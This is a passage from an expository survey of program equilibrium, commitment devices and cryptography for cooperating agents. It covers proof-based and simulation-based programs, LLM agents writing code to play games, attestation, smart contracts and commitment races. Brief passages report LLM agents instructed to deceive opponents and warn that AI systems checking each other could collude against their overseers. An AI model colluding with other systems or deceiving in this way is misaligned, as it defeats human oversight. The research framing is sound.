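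Peano arithmetic can prove this line, because it follows from the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

The five-and-ten agent reasoned in the same way and took the smaller bill. In both cases, acting on a proof makes the proved statement true, so the outcome depends on which statement the designer tells the program to look for. If both programs instead searched for a proof that the other defects, defected if they found one, and otherwise cooperated, they would both defect by the same argument.

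Two versions of FairBot will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different axioms, as long as the two sets of axioms have enough in common. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against unconditional cooperators.

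PrudentBot needs a stronger set of axioms for its second proof. To prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, PrudentBot has to rule out that FairBot finds a false proof that the program cooperates. This requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the assumption as an axiom.

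Exploiting unconditional cooperators may not always be wise. Oesterheld suggested that a strategic player might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and others that check how their opponent treats such a program. An opponent who exploits the unconditional cooperator would then lose to the others.

### Limits on the search

Barasz and colleagues mostly work with idealised programs that can search proofs of any length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, asked what happens if FairBot gives up once it has checked every proof of up to k characters. Two such programs cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though it seems that each would wait for the other, run out of time and defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none gave the right answer with a valid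 argument.

His version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. Suppose the axioms prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the axioms prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that two FairBots with search limit k cooperate, and f(k) is k.

The theorem works because the self-referential argument has a fixed length except where it mentions k, and writing k in binary takes only about log₂ k digits (333 if k is 10^100). The proof that the programs need therefore grows far more slowly than the limit on their search, and it fits within that limit once k is large enough.

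Critch extended the result to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other does, even if different people wrote them with different search limits. Each program's search limit must increase with the length of its opponent's text, and both limits must exceed a threshold, for which Critch gives no figure. A blind search through every text of up to k characters would take time exponential in k, so the theorem shows that limited agents can cooperate in this way, but not that they can do so with little computation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since checked results of this kind with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Some of their results still depend on an open question about how long the proofs are.

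A simpler program doesn't need Löb's theorem. It searches for a proof that if it cooperates, the other program will too, and cooperates if it finds one. When it faces a copy of itself, both halves of that statement describe the same behaviour, so the proof is trivial. The proof is still easy if the copy's source code has a few extra spaces.

All these programs can work only if their opponents are simple enough to prove things about. Oesterheld doubted that many practical programs are that simple. Filan treated the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs agents might have about each other, but neither he nor Oesterheld was sure that Löb's theorem has a counterpart for beliefs held without proof.

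### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also find out what its opponent will do by running it. Alice's program could run Bob's program, with her own as the input, and copy the result. But if Bob's program does the same, it will run hers, which will run his, and neither will ever produce an output.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixed this by adding randomness. Its program cooperates with a small probability ε, without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies its move. If two of these programs meet, each call has probability ε of being the last. With ε = 0.1, the chain contains 10 calls on average, counting the original one. The last call returns "cooperate", and every call before it copies that answer, so the two programs always cooperate.

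Suppose an opponent always defects. One time in ten, Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and the opponent gets 5. The rest of the time, the simulation reveals a defection, the program copies it, and the opponent gets 1. The average is

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4,

compared with 3 for cooperating. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. An opponent that cooperates with probability q gets 1.4 + 2.5q − 0.9q² on average, if its random choices in the simulation are independent of those in the real game. This rises all the way from 1.4 at q = 0 to 3 at q = 1. If ε were above 1/3, an opponent could gain by defecting occasionally, and the pair would no longer be an equilibrium.

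A smaller ε reduces the gain from defecting but lengthens the chain of calls. With ε = 0.01, a program that always defects gets only 1.04, but two cooperating programs need 100 calls on average. Filan thought these repeated calls were wasteful. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and work out the result without running every call.

The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Like tit for tat, the program cooperates with opponents that always cooperate. Oesterheld's construction turns any strategy that reacts only to the last move into a program for the one-shot game, and an opponent can exploit that program only as much as it could exploit the original strategy.

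An advantage of simulation is that a program can run an opponent without analysing it. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) therefore recommend simulation for programs that are hard to interpret, such as neural networks. It may be difficult to prove anything about what a neural network does.

The two kinds of program also cooperate with each other. Suppose Alice submits the program that looks for a proof of "if this program cooperates, so does the other", and Bob submits Oesterheld's. Bob's program either cooperates outright or simulates Alice's and copies its action, so the proof is easy to find. Alice's program therefore cooperates, and so does Bob's.

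With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so with ε = 0.1 every call starts 1.8 new ones on average. New simulations then tend to start faster than old ones finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper et al.) solves this by giving every simulation the same list of random numbers. Each call checks the first number on the list, stops if it is below ε, and otherwise removes it and passes on the rest. All the simulations therefore stop at the same place on the list.

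If the players share the list, such programs can reach the same outcomes as Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs. Cooper and colleagues proved that without a shared list, programs based on simulation cannot reach all of those outcomes. Suppose Alice defects with a small probability, and Bob and a third player, Carol, can punish her only by acting together. Alice may defect in Bob's simulation but cooperate in Carol's, in which case Bob punishes alone and the punishment fails. Cryptography could directly help here, because the players could generate a shared list with a coin-tossing protocol such as Blum's after they have submitted their programs.

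### Language models that write and read programs

Until recently, almost all work on program equilibrium was theoretical, partly because few agents could read an unfamiliar program and respond to it. Neural networks cannot easily read each other, because a network's behaviour is spread over millions of numbers and very different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*). Language models can avoid this problem by writing their strategies as ordinary code and reading each other's code.

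Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can read strategies. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They removed comments and class names, which might have given the answer away, and in a harder version they replaced every name with a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time in the easier version and 84% in the harder one. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model tested was right 44% of the time in the harder version, and 66% when it reasoned step by step. All the models were less accurate on strategies that involve chance.

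These models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. But the question was also much easier than FairBot's. The imagined opponent always cooperates, without reading any program, so a model only has to trace one program through 10 rounds and never has to analyze a program that is also analyzing it.

In their second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models play against each other by writing code. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of that colour. Each agent wrote a Python program that could read its opponent's program, and the two programs then played 10 rounds. Before the next match, each agent saw the results and its opponent's latest code, and wrote a new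 program. Each pairing had 10 runs of 10 matches, and every agent used the same model, Kimi K2.

The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints, but they did not score substantially more than their opponents. The agents told not to deceive concentrated on defences and were the main group to imitate their opponents' code. These results suggest that agents gain less from deception when their code is readable, at least when both sides use equally capable models. The experiment used only one model and 10 runs for each pairing, so it isn't strong evidence about agents in general.

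Lin and colleagues use a language model to improve a program step by step against a fixed opponent. The model reads the opponent's code, rewrites its own, and gets feedback from the game's payoffs and from tests of whether the code runs. They report that this works in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents gather food on a grid. These tasks mostly reward players for working together, so the results give little evidence about whether agents would cooperate when they could gain by defecting.

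### Showing that the published program is the one that acts

In these experiments, the researchers ran the code that the agents submitted. The theory likewise assumes, as Duclaux and colleagues state, that each program receives the exact program its opponent will run. No proof or simulation can check this assumption. Suppose Alice publishes FairBot but runs a program that always defects. Bob's FairBot proves that the published program will cooperate, so it cooperates and Alice gets 5. Bob has the same incentive to switch programs. If neither can detect the switch, both will defect and get 1.

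A commitment scheme solves only part of this problem. If Alice and Bob exchange commitments to their programs before revealing them, each knows that the other chose a program before reading theirs, but Alice could still run a program other than the one she revealed.

Remote attestation lets Bob detect whether Alice has switched programs, because he can compare the program her chip reports with the one she published. Alice could still ignore the chip's output and make a different move herself. To prevent this, the program can create a signing key inside the chip, and whoever runs the game can accept only moves signed with that key. Bob still has to trust the manufacturer and trust that Alice cannot break into a chip in her possession.

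Alice could instead send Bob a succinct proof of execution, a short string showing that a given program, run on a given input, produced a given output. Bob can check the proof much faster than he could run the program. He would learn that Alice's published program, when it read his, returned "cooperate". He wouldn't have to trust a manufacturer, but he would rely on a computational assumption. In some systems, he would also have to trust that whoever set up the system destroyed certain secret numbers. Producing the proof usually takes far more work than running the program. If the program uses random numbers, as Oesterheld's does, the proof must also show where they came from. Otherwise Alice could keep trying new ones until she liked the result.

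The players could also put both programs on a public blockchain, where many computers run the same stored code and compare the results. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) cites Ethereum as a setting where programs can already read each other. The players then don't need to trust each other's machines, but they do have to trust that the people who would falsify the results don't control enough of the network to succeed.

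These methods work best when a move is a piece of data, such as a payment or a bid, because a court or contract can then reject any move that lacks the right signature or proof.

How reliable the check has to be depends on the payoffs. Suppose it catches a false program with probability d, and Bob defects whenever it does. Alice gets 5(1 − d) + 1 × d = 5 − 4d on average by cheating and 3 by being honest, so a check that catches more than half of false programs is enough to deter her. If she could get 101 by defecting against a cooperator, the check would have to catch more than 98% of them. Cryptographers usually aim for a negligible chance of failure, but two agents playing for small stakes could accept a much higher one.

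Duclaux and colleagues study agents with partial knowledge of each other's programs. In their model, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be using. The model reduces to the ordinary program game if the distribution always identifies the right program, and to the original prisoner's dilemma if it never depends on the opponent's program. In their experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulated populations where strategies with higher payoffs spread. They also see this as a warning, because some methods for overseeing AI systems rely on the systems checking each other, and the systems could instead cooperate by colluding against the people who rely on the checks.

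An agent whose program is public may still have private information. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton give each agent a device that reveals private information only under conditions the agent has chosen, and these conditions can depend on the other agent's device. An agent that would be vulnerable if it disclosed something unilaterally can then make disclosure part of a bargain, though this helps only if the other side can check the information. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator, and they show how programs could implement the device approximately.

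### Agents who reason alike

Some theorists think that sufficiently similar agents can cooperate without any of these devices. Barasz and colleagues trace the argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. Suppose Alice knows that Bob is as rational as she is and faces the same choice. She can expect Bob to choose whatever she does, just as two good students who work out the same sum will get the same answer. The possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation, which gives her 3, and mutual defection, which gives her 1, so she should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality".

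The usual objection is that Alice's choice does not cause Bob's. Whatever he does, she gets more by defecting, even if he is likely to reason the same way. Ken Binmore modelled players as machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before the game, but still considered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational.

Critch challenges the objection with an example in which two FairBots in separate rooms print their answers at the same moment. Although what one prints has no effect on what the other prints, a program can't gain by printing "defect" against FairBot. FairBot can't prove that such a program will cooperate, so it defects too, and no program can get 5 against it. This is a good reply for programs that have read each other, because each program's answer depends on the other's text, but Alice and Bob only believe that they are alike.

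That belief has to be strong to justify cooperating. Suppose Alice thinks Bob will make the same choice as her with probability s, whichever she chooses. If she accepts Rapoport's reasoning, she expects 3s from cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s from defecting. Cooperation is better only if s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

A player also needs to know that the two programs are alike in the right respect, since they can share a million lines and differ in the one that chooses the move. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that earlier writers discussed only informally whether to cooperate with agents who are not exact copies. In the setting it proposes, each program receives a single number that measures how different the two programs are and chooses its move based on that number. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* makes the stronger assumption that the players would have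 predicted each other correctly even if they had chosen differently. Reading a program doesn't guarantee this, because its owner might have submitted a different one.

People can rarely tell how similarly they reason. Oesterheld remarked that this is hard to judge even for brothers who grew up together. Two copies of the same language model are a much clearer case, and comparing hashes could show that they are copies. But each would still need evidence that the hash it received was computed from the program that will act.

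## Devices that bind an agent's later choices

A published program commits its owner only if the owner cannot replace it or override its moves. A smart contract enforces this by keeping the program and the money it controls on a network that no single party runs. Secure hardware does so by keeping the program in a chip that the owner cannot easily break into. Either device turns a cryptographic guarantee about data into a limit on what an agent can do later, which is what Schelling meant by commitment.

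### Contracts and sealed programs

In Schelling's example, a house buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for the house, but the seller could pay the third party to call off the bet. A smart contract can prevent this. The buyer writes a short program that returns his deposit at the end of the year unless he has paid more than $16,000 for the house, in which case it destroys the deposit. He puts the program on a blockchain and transfers $5,000 to its address. The network's computers check each other's results, and nobody holds a key to the money, so it can leave the address only under the program's rules. The seller can read those rules and check the balance, but he can't pay anyone to release the buyer from them.

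*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) treats a commitment made through a smart contract as being as strong as the network's cryptographic security. It also studies contracts that make one player's action depend on another's. For example, two investors could each lock up money under a rule that sets their own contribution according to the other's. Rules like this can sustain efficient outcomes that are not Nash equilibria of the original game.

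A contract can act only on what reaches the blockchain. If the house is sold by paper deed, somebody has to report the price, and the buyer's commitment is then only as reliable as that person. The penalty also cannot exceed the deposit, so a poor agent cannot commit itself as firmly as a rich one.

When an agent runs on secure hardware, its program creates a signing key inside the chip. The agent's owner transfers an account or a sum of money to that key, and can then use it only through the program. Remote attestation shows everyone else which program holds the key. Unlike a smart contract, whose code and data anyone can read, the program can keep secrets. It can also be as large as a language model. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests in which this protection slowed NVIDIA's Hopper chips by no more than 7%. However, whoever has the machine can switch it off, so the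 program can more easily guarantee that it won't do something than that it will. The two devices can work together if a smart contract holds the money and pays it out when it receives a message signed by the attested program.

### Weaknesses of real commitment devices

Theories of cooperation usually assume that commitments hold. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) compares this assumption with what happens on blockchains, where programs have already competed for very large sums.

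One weakness of commitments made on a blockchain is that a block producer chooses which transactions to include and in what order. She can see what others have submitted, simulate the results, and insert her own transaction just before or after theirs. An auctioneer who can see the bids can exploit them in a similar way. Suppose the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and the bids are 100 and 60. The auctioneer can insert a false bid of 99 and collect 99 instead of 60. A commitment scheme helps because it hides the bids from her, so she doesn't know what false bid to submit.

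Another weakness is that proving a program ran correctly is slow. When Sun and colleagues wrote, proving this for a neural network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, made it run 10 to 20 times slower. Most deployed systems therefore accepted results without proof and penalised anyone they caught cheating. This fails when the gain from a single deception exceeds the penalty, and Sun and colleagues cite losses of $20 million from commitments with such payoffs.

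Some methods of cooperation require each agent to know the other's internal parameters. An agent that wants to keep its parameters private can show them to a mediator, who vouches for them. But the mediator can take a bribe to misreport them, and no single agent could prove it. Checking identities does little to prevent such collusion, because a software agent can easily open many accounts. Even if the device works perfectly, its users may give it false reports.

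Sun and colleagues show by example that these failures occur, but not how often. Most of the failures involve the people and machines around the commitment rather than the cryptography itself.

### Selling a secret to a buyer who can forget it

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a paradox in the sale of information. A buyer wants to see the information before paying, but once he has seen it, he has no reason to pay. Schlegel and Sun argue that a buyer who could credibly promise to forget would remove the paradox. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves a reminder that it has done so.

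In their game, the seller knows which of four states the world is in, and the buyer has to choose between two actions, A and B. The right action is A in state 1 and B in state 2. In states 3 and 4 it makes no difference to the buyer, but a third party would pay to know which of the two it is. With illustrative payoffs, and all four states equally likely:

| State | Buyer's payoff from A | Buyer's payoff from B | Third party's price for knowing the state |
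|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the seller asks for 3. If she shows the buyer that the state is 1, he chooses A and keeps all 8 rather than paying her and keeping 5. The same is true in state 2. In state 3 or 4 he would learn something that he could offer to the third party himself, and competition would drive its price down. Disclosing the state therefore never benefits the seller and sometimes hurts her, so she keeps it to herself. The buyer won't pay in advance either, because she could then tell him anything. On average, he gets 2 by guessing between A and B, and she gets 1 from the third party.

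With the pill, the buyer puts 3 in escrow and then sees the state. He can keep the information and let the payment go through, or take the pill and get his money back. In state 1 or 2, keeping the information gives him 8 − 3 = 5, and forgetting it leaves him with a guess worth 4, so he pays. In state 3 or 4, the information is worth at most 2 to him, so he takes the refund. Afterwards he can infer from the refund that the state was 3 or 4, but not which, so he has nothing to sell. The buyer and the seller now get 2.5 each on average.

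In this equilibrium, a buyer who has forgotten must choose between A and B at random. If he always chose A, he could ask for a refund in state 1 and still get the 8. A buyer who planned ahead would want to do this, because he could then learn something from the refund itself. If a program acts for the buyer, attestation offers a remedy by letting the seller check beforehand that the program pays in both states, provided she can understand it.

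Schlegel and Sun describe an American agent in Moscow who wants to sell a list of names to the KGB and can hardly rely on a court. With a pill that erases memory, the buyer could inspect the list and forget it if he declined to buy. The KGB could also make the seller take the pill so that he couldn't sell the list again. For people this is only a thought experiment, but an artificial agent could run a copy of itself on secure hardware, let the copy inspect the information, release only its verdict, and delete the copy if it declines to buy.

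The seller then has to trust that the chip is genuine and that the attested program can send out only its verdict. The seller must also trust that the information reaches the chip encrypted, so that no readable copy exists elsewhere, and that the chip does not leak. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that have extracted secrets from such chips by observing the timing of their memory caches, the instructions they execute in advance, or the places in memory they look up. Programmers can disguise memory look-ups, which slows the program somewhat. But a single leak is enough to ruin the sale, because nobody can make the buyer forget the leaked information.

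### Negotiating inside the chip

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to an inventor who needs an investor. In its model, an idea is worth ω to the two parties together, but the inventor gets only a fraction α of that if she develops it alone. If ω is 0.8 and α is 1/2, she can make 0.4 by herself. The investor can use whatever she discloses without paying for it, so she discloses nothing.

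On secure hardware, each side sends an agent instead. The investor gives his agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives hers the idea. The agents examine the idea and bargain over a price inside the hardware. If both accept, the investor receives the idea and the inventor receives the money. If either withdraws, the hardware deletes the session. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from trade equally. The inventor then gets a share of (1 + α)/2, which is 0.6 in the example, and the investor gets the remaining 0.2. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) notes that an inventor does best under this arrangement by telling her agent to disclose everything.

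Stephenson and colleagues also estimate how valuable a secret such hardware can protect. The parties divide the secret among chips from different providers, so that any k providers could reconstruct it together but fewer could not. Suppose each provider's breach has an independent probability p of detection, and detection costs a provider C. All k escape with probability (1 − p)^k, and each then gains ω/k. Collusion doesn't pay as long as

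ω ≤ kC × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1/2, one provider can protect a secret worth up to C, and three providers can protect a secret worth up to 21C. If p is 1/10, three providers can protect only about 1.1C. The result depends heavily on how often providers would be caught, which is hard to estimate for an attack that leaves no trace. If an idea is too valuable to protect completely, the inventor can still disclose part of it.

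The agents also have to judge the invention well, but Stephenson and colleagues find that the budget limit and the inventor's right to refuse preserve most of the gains when agents make random errors.

### Commitments that cost the other party

Forgetting doesn't always help both sides. Schlegel and Sun take an example from Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory. A shop sells the same customer one item a day for two days. The shop knows only that the item's value to him is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the shop remembers him, a purchase on the first day reveals that he values the item highly, so it charges him more on the second. He anticipates this, which makes him less willing to buy on the first day. The shop's best plan is to charge 0.3 on the first day, then on the second day 0.6 if he bought and 0.3 if he didn't. He buys on the first day only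 if the item is worth at least 0.6 to him, and the shop earns 0.45 on average.

If the shop visibly forgets its customers, it can charge 0.5 each day and earn 0.5 on average. But at that price the customer's average gain is 0.25, down from 0.325 when the shop can't commit, so he loses more than the shop gains.

The ultimatum game shows this conflict more starkly. A proposer offers the responder some of 10 coins. If she accepts, they divide the coins as he proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. She does better by accepting one coin than by refusing, so he offers one and keeps nine. Now suppose that before he makes an offer, she deploys a smart contract that makes her refuse anything below nine. He can get one coin by offering nine, or nothing by offering less. The result depends on who commits first:

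| Commitments | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 |
| Responder first commits to refuse less than 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Proposer first commits to offer only 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Both make these commitments without seeing the other's | 0 | 0 |

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, give a general model of such contracts, representing a game as a tree in which every branch is a possible move. A player who deploys a contract cuts off some of their own branches in advance. In the ultimatum game, for example, the responder cuts off "accept" after every offer below nine. If only one player can deploy a contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds as well as possible. Having this power never hurts the leader, because a contract can also leave every branch in place.

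If both players can deploy contracts, the advantage goes to whoever deploys first, however tough the later contract is, because the first contract's terms can depend on the second. Suppose the proposer goes first with a contract that offers the responder one coin if she has not restricted her choices in any way, and nothing if she has. A tough contract would now bring her nothing, so she deploys none and accepts the coin.

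In one of Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's examples, the leader commits to an infinitely bad outcome for both players unless the follower makes a choice that gains the leader 1 and loses the follower 1. The follower gives in, so the leader never has to carry out the threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* likewise warns that credible commitment also makes extortion possible. Learning agents can discover such tactics without instruction. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which one agent learned to propose contracts that left the others almost none of the gains from cooperation. Sun and colleagues also expect agents to compete for the leader's position, for example by flooding the network to block other agents' commitments.

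Choosing the best contract can also be very hard. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast algorithm for two contracts in a game without hidden information. They conjecture that the problem is NP-complete for three contracts and prove that it is PSPACE-hard when the number of contracts is unlimited. No known algorithm solves NP-complete or PSPACE-hard problems efficiently in every case. Agents who share a blockchain with many others may therefore have to commit before they can work out the consequences.

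Commitment can also protect against threats. Schlegel and Sun describe a gang that kills business owners who offer it too little, because this frightens later victims into paying more. If all the owners visibly forget what the gang has done, the gang can't build a reputation, so it accepts small payments. An owner gains nothing by forgetting alone, because the gang would still kill him to frighten the others.

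### The race to commit first

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that the advantage of going first could lead capable agents into disaster. His argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely for their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and it makes threats if others will give in. It therefore wants to commit before the others do. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

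Here, an agent commits "first" if the other agent learns of its commitment while still able to adapt, regardless of which commits earlier in time. An agent can commit today to influence another that won't exist for years, if the later agent will learn of the commitment before making its own. Thinking longer would help an agent choose a better commitment, but it might also reveal that another agent has already committed, and then the best response might be to submit. So each agent has a reason to commit while it still knows little.

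Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, two standard formulas for dividing a gain that sometimes give different results. When the agents meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments force them to fight. He adds that artificial agents could make such commitments more easily than people, because they could alter their own code.

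Critics reply that a sensible agent wouldn't just give in to whoever committed first. Suppose two agents are splitting ten coins, and the responder considers five each fair. If the proposer insists on keeping nine, she can accept with probability slightly below 5/9. He then expects slightly less than 9 × 5/9 = 5 coins, so he does no better than with a fair offer. This policy also limits the damage from honest disagreement. If he sincerely thinks six coins are his fair share, she accepts with probability just below 5/6, and they fail to agree only about one time in six.

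The reply works only if the proposer knows her policy before he commits and believes that she will follow it. Her policy is itself a commitment, because once he has made his offer, she would get more by accepting it every time. It is less dangerous than a flat refusal, but nobody has shown how to extend it beyond one simple game to agents with many options and different ideas of fairness.

### Improvements that leave bargaining positions alone

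In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced a different approach, the safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, and sometimes better off, however they would have played the original, so the players don't have to agree on who would have won. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, players delegate the game to representatives and jointly instruct them to act as if the payoffs were different. But each player then has to show what their representative is really trying to achieve, which is much harder than showing which program it is.

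Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, avoid this by using only promises that anyone can check afterwards from the players' actions. In their main example, two countries dispute a sea passage. Each can announce a claim or send its navy. The table gives the payoffs in the original game and, after the arrow, in a replacement the countries could agree to play.

| | Country B announces | Country B sends navy |
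|---|---|---|
| **Country A announces** | 2, 2 → 3.2, 3.2 | 0, 5 → 2, 5 |
| **Country A sends navy** | 5, 0 → 5, 2 | −10, −10 → −4, −4 |

(Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last cell, but their formula gives −4.)

If each country expects to get close to 5, they cannot agree on any fixed settlement, because no outcome gives them more than 7 in total. They can still agree on the replacement.

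1. Each country secretly chooses "announce" or "navy" as a token, a choice that has no effect by itself. The countries exchange cryptographic commitments to their tokens and then open them.
2. The agreement assigns a lottery over real actions to each pair of tokens. The countries run the lottery with a cryptographic coin toss.
3. Both countries carry out the result. A court can punish a country that doesn't, or it can lose its reputation.

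The lotteries can include actions that neither country would choose on its own. Each country could also claim the whole passage, including the other's waters, but this is always worse for it than claiming only the disputed part. If both claim the whole passage and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. A lottery that picks A to send its navy with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3 therefore gives A 5 and B 2 on average, as in the bottom left cell.

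Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.6v + 2 in the replacement. This shrinks all differences between outcomes by the same factor, so neither country has more or less reason to send its navy than before. For example, in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each sends its navy with probability 3/13 in both games. If the countries had only made war less damaging, sending the navy would have become more tempting.

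Sauerberg and Oesterheld's main result for two players identifies which games allow a replacement of this kind. They first remove strategies that are always worse than some alternative, then count the different Pareto-optimal pairs of payoffs that could still result. If there are none, a replacement always exists. If there is one, the answer depends on whether that outcome is the best or worst for each player, and on some further conditions. If there are two or more, no replacement exists. This is because a Pareto-optimal outcome has to keep its payoffs, since nothing can improve it for one player without hurting the other, and each player's new payoffs must be a straight-line function of the old ones. With two such outcomes, the line leaves two different values unchanged and therefore leaves every value unchanged, so the replacement would be identical to the original game.

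This rules out some of the games where players most need help. In the earlier game of chicken, every outcome except the crash is Pareto optimal, and so is every accepted division in the ultimatum game.

If the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, a safe improvement exists whenever some possible outcome is not Pareto optimal. They agree to replace each such outcome with a better one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies this idea to programs that renegotiate when the result of their default moves would be inefficient. But the players' defaults must stay the same once they know about the agreement. Suppose clashing commitments in the ultimatum game gave each player one coin instead of nothing. A proposer who faced a demand for nine coins would then get one coin whether he conceded or not, so he would have no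 reason to concede.

A sequel, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), also lets players pay each other, destroy some of their own winnings, or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the tokens. If an outsider is willing to buy such a contract, a safe improvement exists in essentially every game where the total payoff can vary, including chicken and the ultimatum game.

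The replacements that use tokens depend on players treating two games alike if the payoffs differ only in scale and starting point. That is more plausible for a program that calculates from payoffs than for a government. Safe improvements also preserve any advantage a player already has. They can make a clash between commitments less wasteful, but they don't give the responder a fairer share if the proposer committed first.

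### When the power to commit helps

The same contract or chip can enforce a helpful commitment or a harmful one, so the technology alone doesn't determine whether both sides benefit. The buyer who promises to forget gives up the chance to use information without paying for it, which makes trade possible. The responder who commits to refusing eight coins gives up the chance to accept a reasonable offer, but this only shifts coins from the proposer to her.

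Commitments are most clearly beneficial when they take effect only if both sides accept them and either side can decline without ending up worse off than before. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose a commitment of this kind, in which agents agree before playing to transfer a fixed share of their future rewards to each other. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, suppose each player gives half of their reward to the other. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 3 and mutual defection still gives each 1, but if only one player defects, both get 2.5. Alice now does better by cooperating whatever Bob does, because she gets 3 instead of 2.5 if he cooperates and 2.5 instead of 1 if he defects. Any share above 40% has this effect. Neither player needs to threaten the other or predict what the other will do, and a smart contract could enforce the transfer if the rewards are money on a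 blockchain.

Even this arrangement is vulnerable to someone who commits earlier. Before they discuss terms, Bob could deploy a contract that lets him sign only if Alice hands over most of her reward. A waiting period before commitments become binding would give her time to respond, but somebody would have to impose it on everyone. On an open blockchain such as Ethereum, anyone who can pay the fee can deploy a contract without asking permission.

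## Cryptography as a model for building a theory of agents

The protocols and devices described so far apply cryptographic tools to dealings between agents. Kosoy thinks agent foundations, which has many vague worries and few agreed definitions, has more to learn from how cryptographers built their theory. They turned vague worries about secrets into definitions exact enough to support theorems.

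### From a leaked secret to a definition

Early cryptographers designed a cipher, imagined how someone might learn the secret, and changed the cipher to prevent it. People considered an algorithm secure until somebody found an attack, and they had no rigorous way to measure its security (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*).

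Defining what a cipher should achieve is hard. If "secure" means that an eavesdropper can't work out the key, then a cipher that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged is secure. If it means that she can't work out the whole message, a cipher that reveals half of every message could still pass. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. This is insecure without randomness, because an eavesdropper could encrypt likely messages herself and compare the results with the ciphertext she intercepted, as Bob could with a hashed bit.

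In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition that covers all these cases. A scheme has semantic security if seeing the ciphertext barely improves an efficient eavesdropper's ability to work out anything about the message except its length.

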